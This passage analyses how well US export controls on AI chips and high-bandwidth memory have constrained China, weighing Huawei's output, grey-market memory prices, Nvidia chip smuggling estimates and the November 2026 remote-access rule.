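Supporters of the controls can point to Huawei's low output. Patel and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the controls had worked, and that without them Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI also attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to the controls, because they limit its memory supply and the processes SMIC can use to make its logic dies. According to Rhodium Group, the AI company Anthropic and many other advocates of strict policy want tighter controls because they think the US has limited time to use its lead before AI starts to build better AI.

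Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that tighter controls would make China self-reliant sooner and that the US would lose a chance to keep it dependent on American computing power. Rakesh Kumar, who wrote *Chip Age*, says the controls have already spurred China to build its own chip industry (Gordon, 2026, *'I told you so'*). Companies on both sides have money at stake. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers.

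The high prices alone are weak evidence that the controls work, because DRAM became about 4.5 times as expensive worldwide in a year, even for buyers who faced no controls. A better measure is how much extra Chinese buyers pay. At the grey-market price of $4,000 a stack, the memory in a 950DT costs $12,000 to $14,000 more than at TrendForce's 2027 prices for HBM4, a difference of about a third of the card's September price. This is probably close to the most the controls could have added through memory costs, since Huawei may have paid much less than $4,000.

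Huawei's output is better evidence of the effect of the HBM controls. If Huawei had made 5 million 910Cs, they would have had the computing power of about 4 million H100s, or 17% of Nvidia's output rather than the actual 4%. But those chips would have needed 40 million stacks of HBM, three times as many as Chinese companies bought before the deadline. Manufacturers had sold out that year, so Huawei would have had to outbid other buyers. Chinese companies might also have bought Nvidia's chips instead of Huawei's if the US had allowed it. The controls therefore probably reduced Huawei's output a lot, though by less than the gap between 4% and 17% suggests.

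The figures also support the argument that Chinese chipmakers have gained a protected market. Mills (2026) reports in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* that Nvidia's share of China's AI server market fell from roughly 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025. Reuters puts the size of China's AI chip market at $50 billion. Cambricon's profits have grown, and MetaX expects to make a profit in 2026. But Beijing also kept Nvidia out by discouraging purchases and banning foreign chips from state-funded data centres. Patel and colleagues note that its push for self-sufficiency is older than the US controls, so Chinese chipmakers would probably have had some protection even without those controls.

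Higher prices help Huawei and Cambricon invest only if they keep the extra money. When a price rise pays for smuggled HBM, the money goes to smugglers and, further up the supply chain, to foreign memory makers. Cambricon's higher margin suggests that it kept some of the increase, though the margin may fall once the more expensive memory appears in its accounts.

The controls have also given CXMT a reason to make HBM despite its low yields, because its Chinese customers cannot freely buy from SK Hynix. But any benefit to China will take years. Epoch AI's optimistic scenario assumes that Chinese makers start 2 million DRAM wafers a month at the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is expected to produce in 2028.

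This difference in timing explains part of the disagreement. Charles Wessner of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026) that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. In Rhodium Group's scenario with strict enforcement, the gap between the US and China grows to 17 times by 2030 if Chinese chip production expands slowly, but falls to 5 times if it expands quickly.

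Smuggling weakens the controls mainly through finished Nvidia chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If all were H100s and each needed about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, that would be about 1.1 million chips. That is more than Huawei's entire 2026 output in H100-equivalents. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the smuggled total in H100-equivalents could be higher. Epoch AI's speculative estimates of smuggled HBM correspond to only about 160,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei's 2026 output.

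Nanos and colleagues base part of their case on trade statistics. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records their first destination. The figures include ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but the servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia have too high an average value to all be ordinary. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the suspicious trade is worth at least $11 billion in 2026. The statistics are good evidence of a large trade but weaker evidence for the exact figure of 1.5 gigawatts, which also relies on private data.

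The US rule of November 2026 is meant to close some of these routes. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from getting around the limits by renting computing power in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November and exempts many chip sales to American-owned companies in the five newly restricted countries if the exporter reports them. The Economist's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* (2026) predicts that the effect will be temporary.

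Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and that Tencent would need longer to train its next model, but he also said US controls would speed up the development of Chinese chips. His colleague James Mitchell saw no effect on Tencent's cloud business, which mostly runs existing models and needs few Chinese chips to do so, Ganglani reports.

In the short term, the rule is likely to make Chinese cards more expensive. Companies that can no longer rent Nvidia chips abroad will look for computing power at home, and Huawei cannot make many more 950DTs until it gets more memory.
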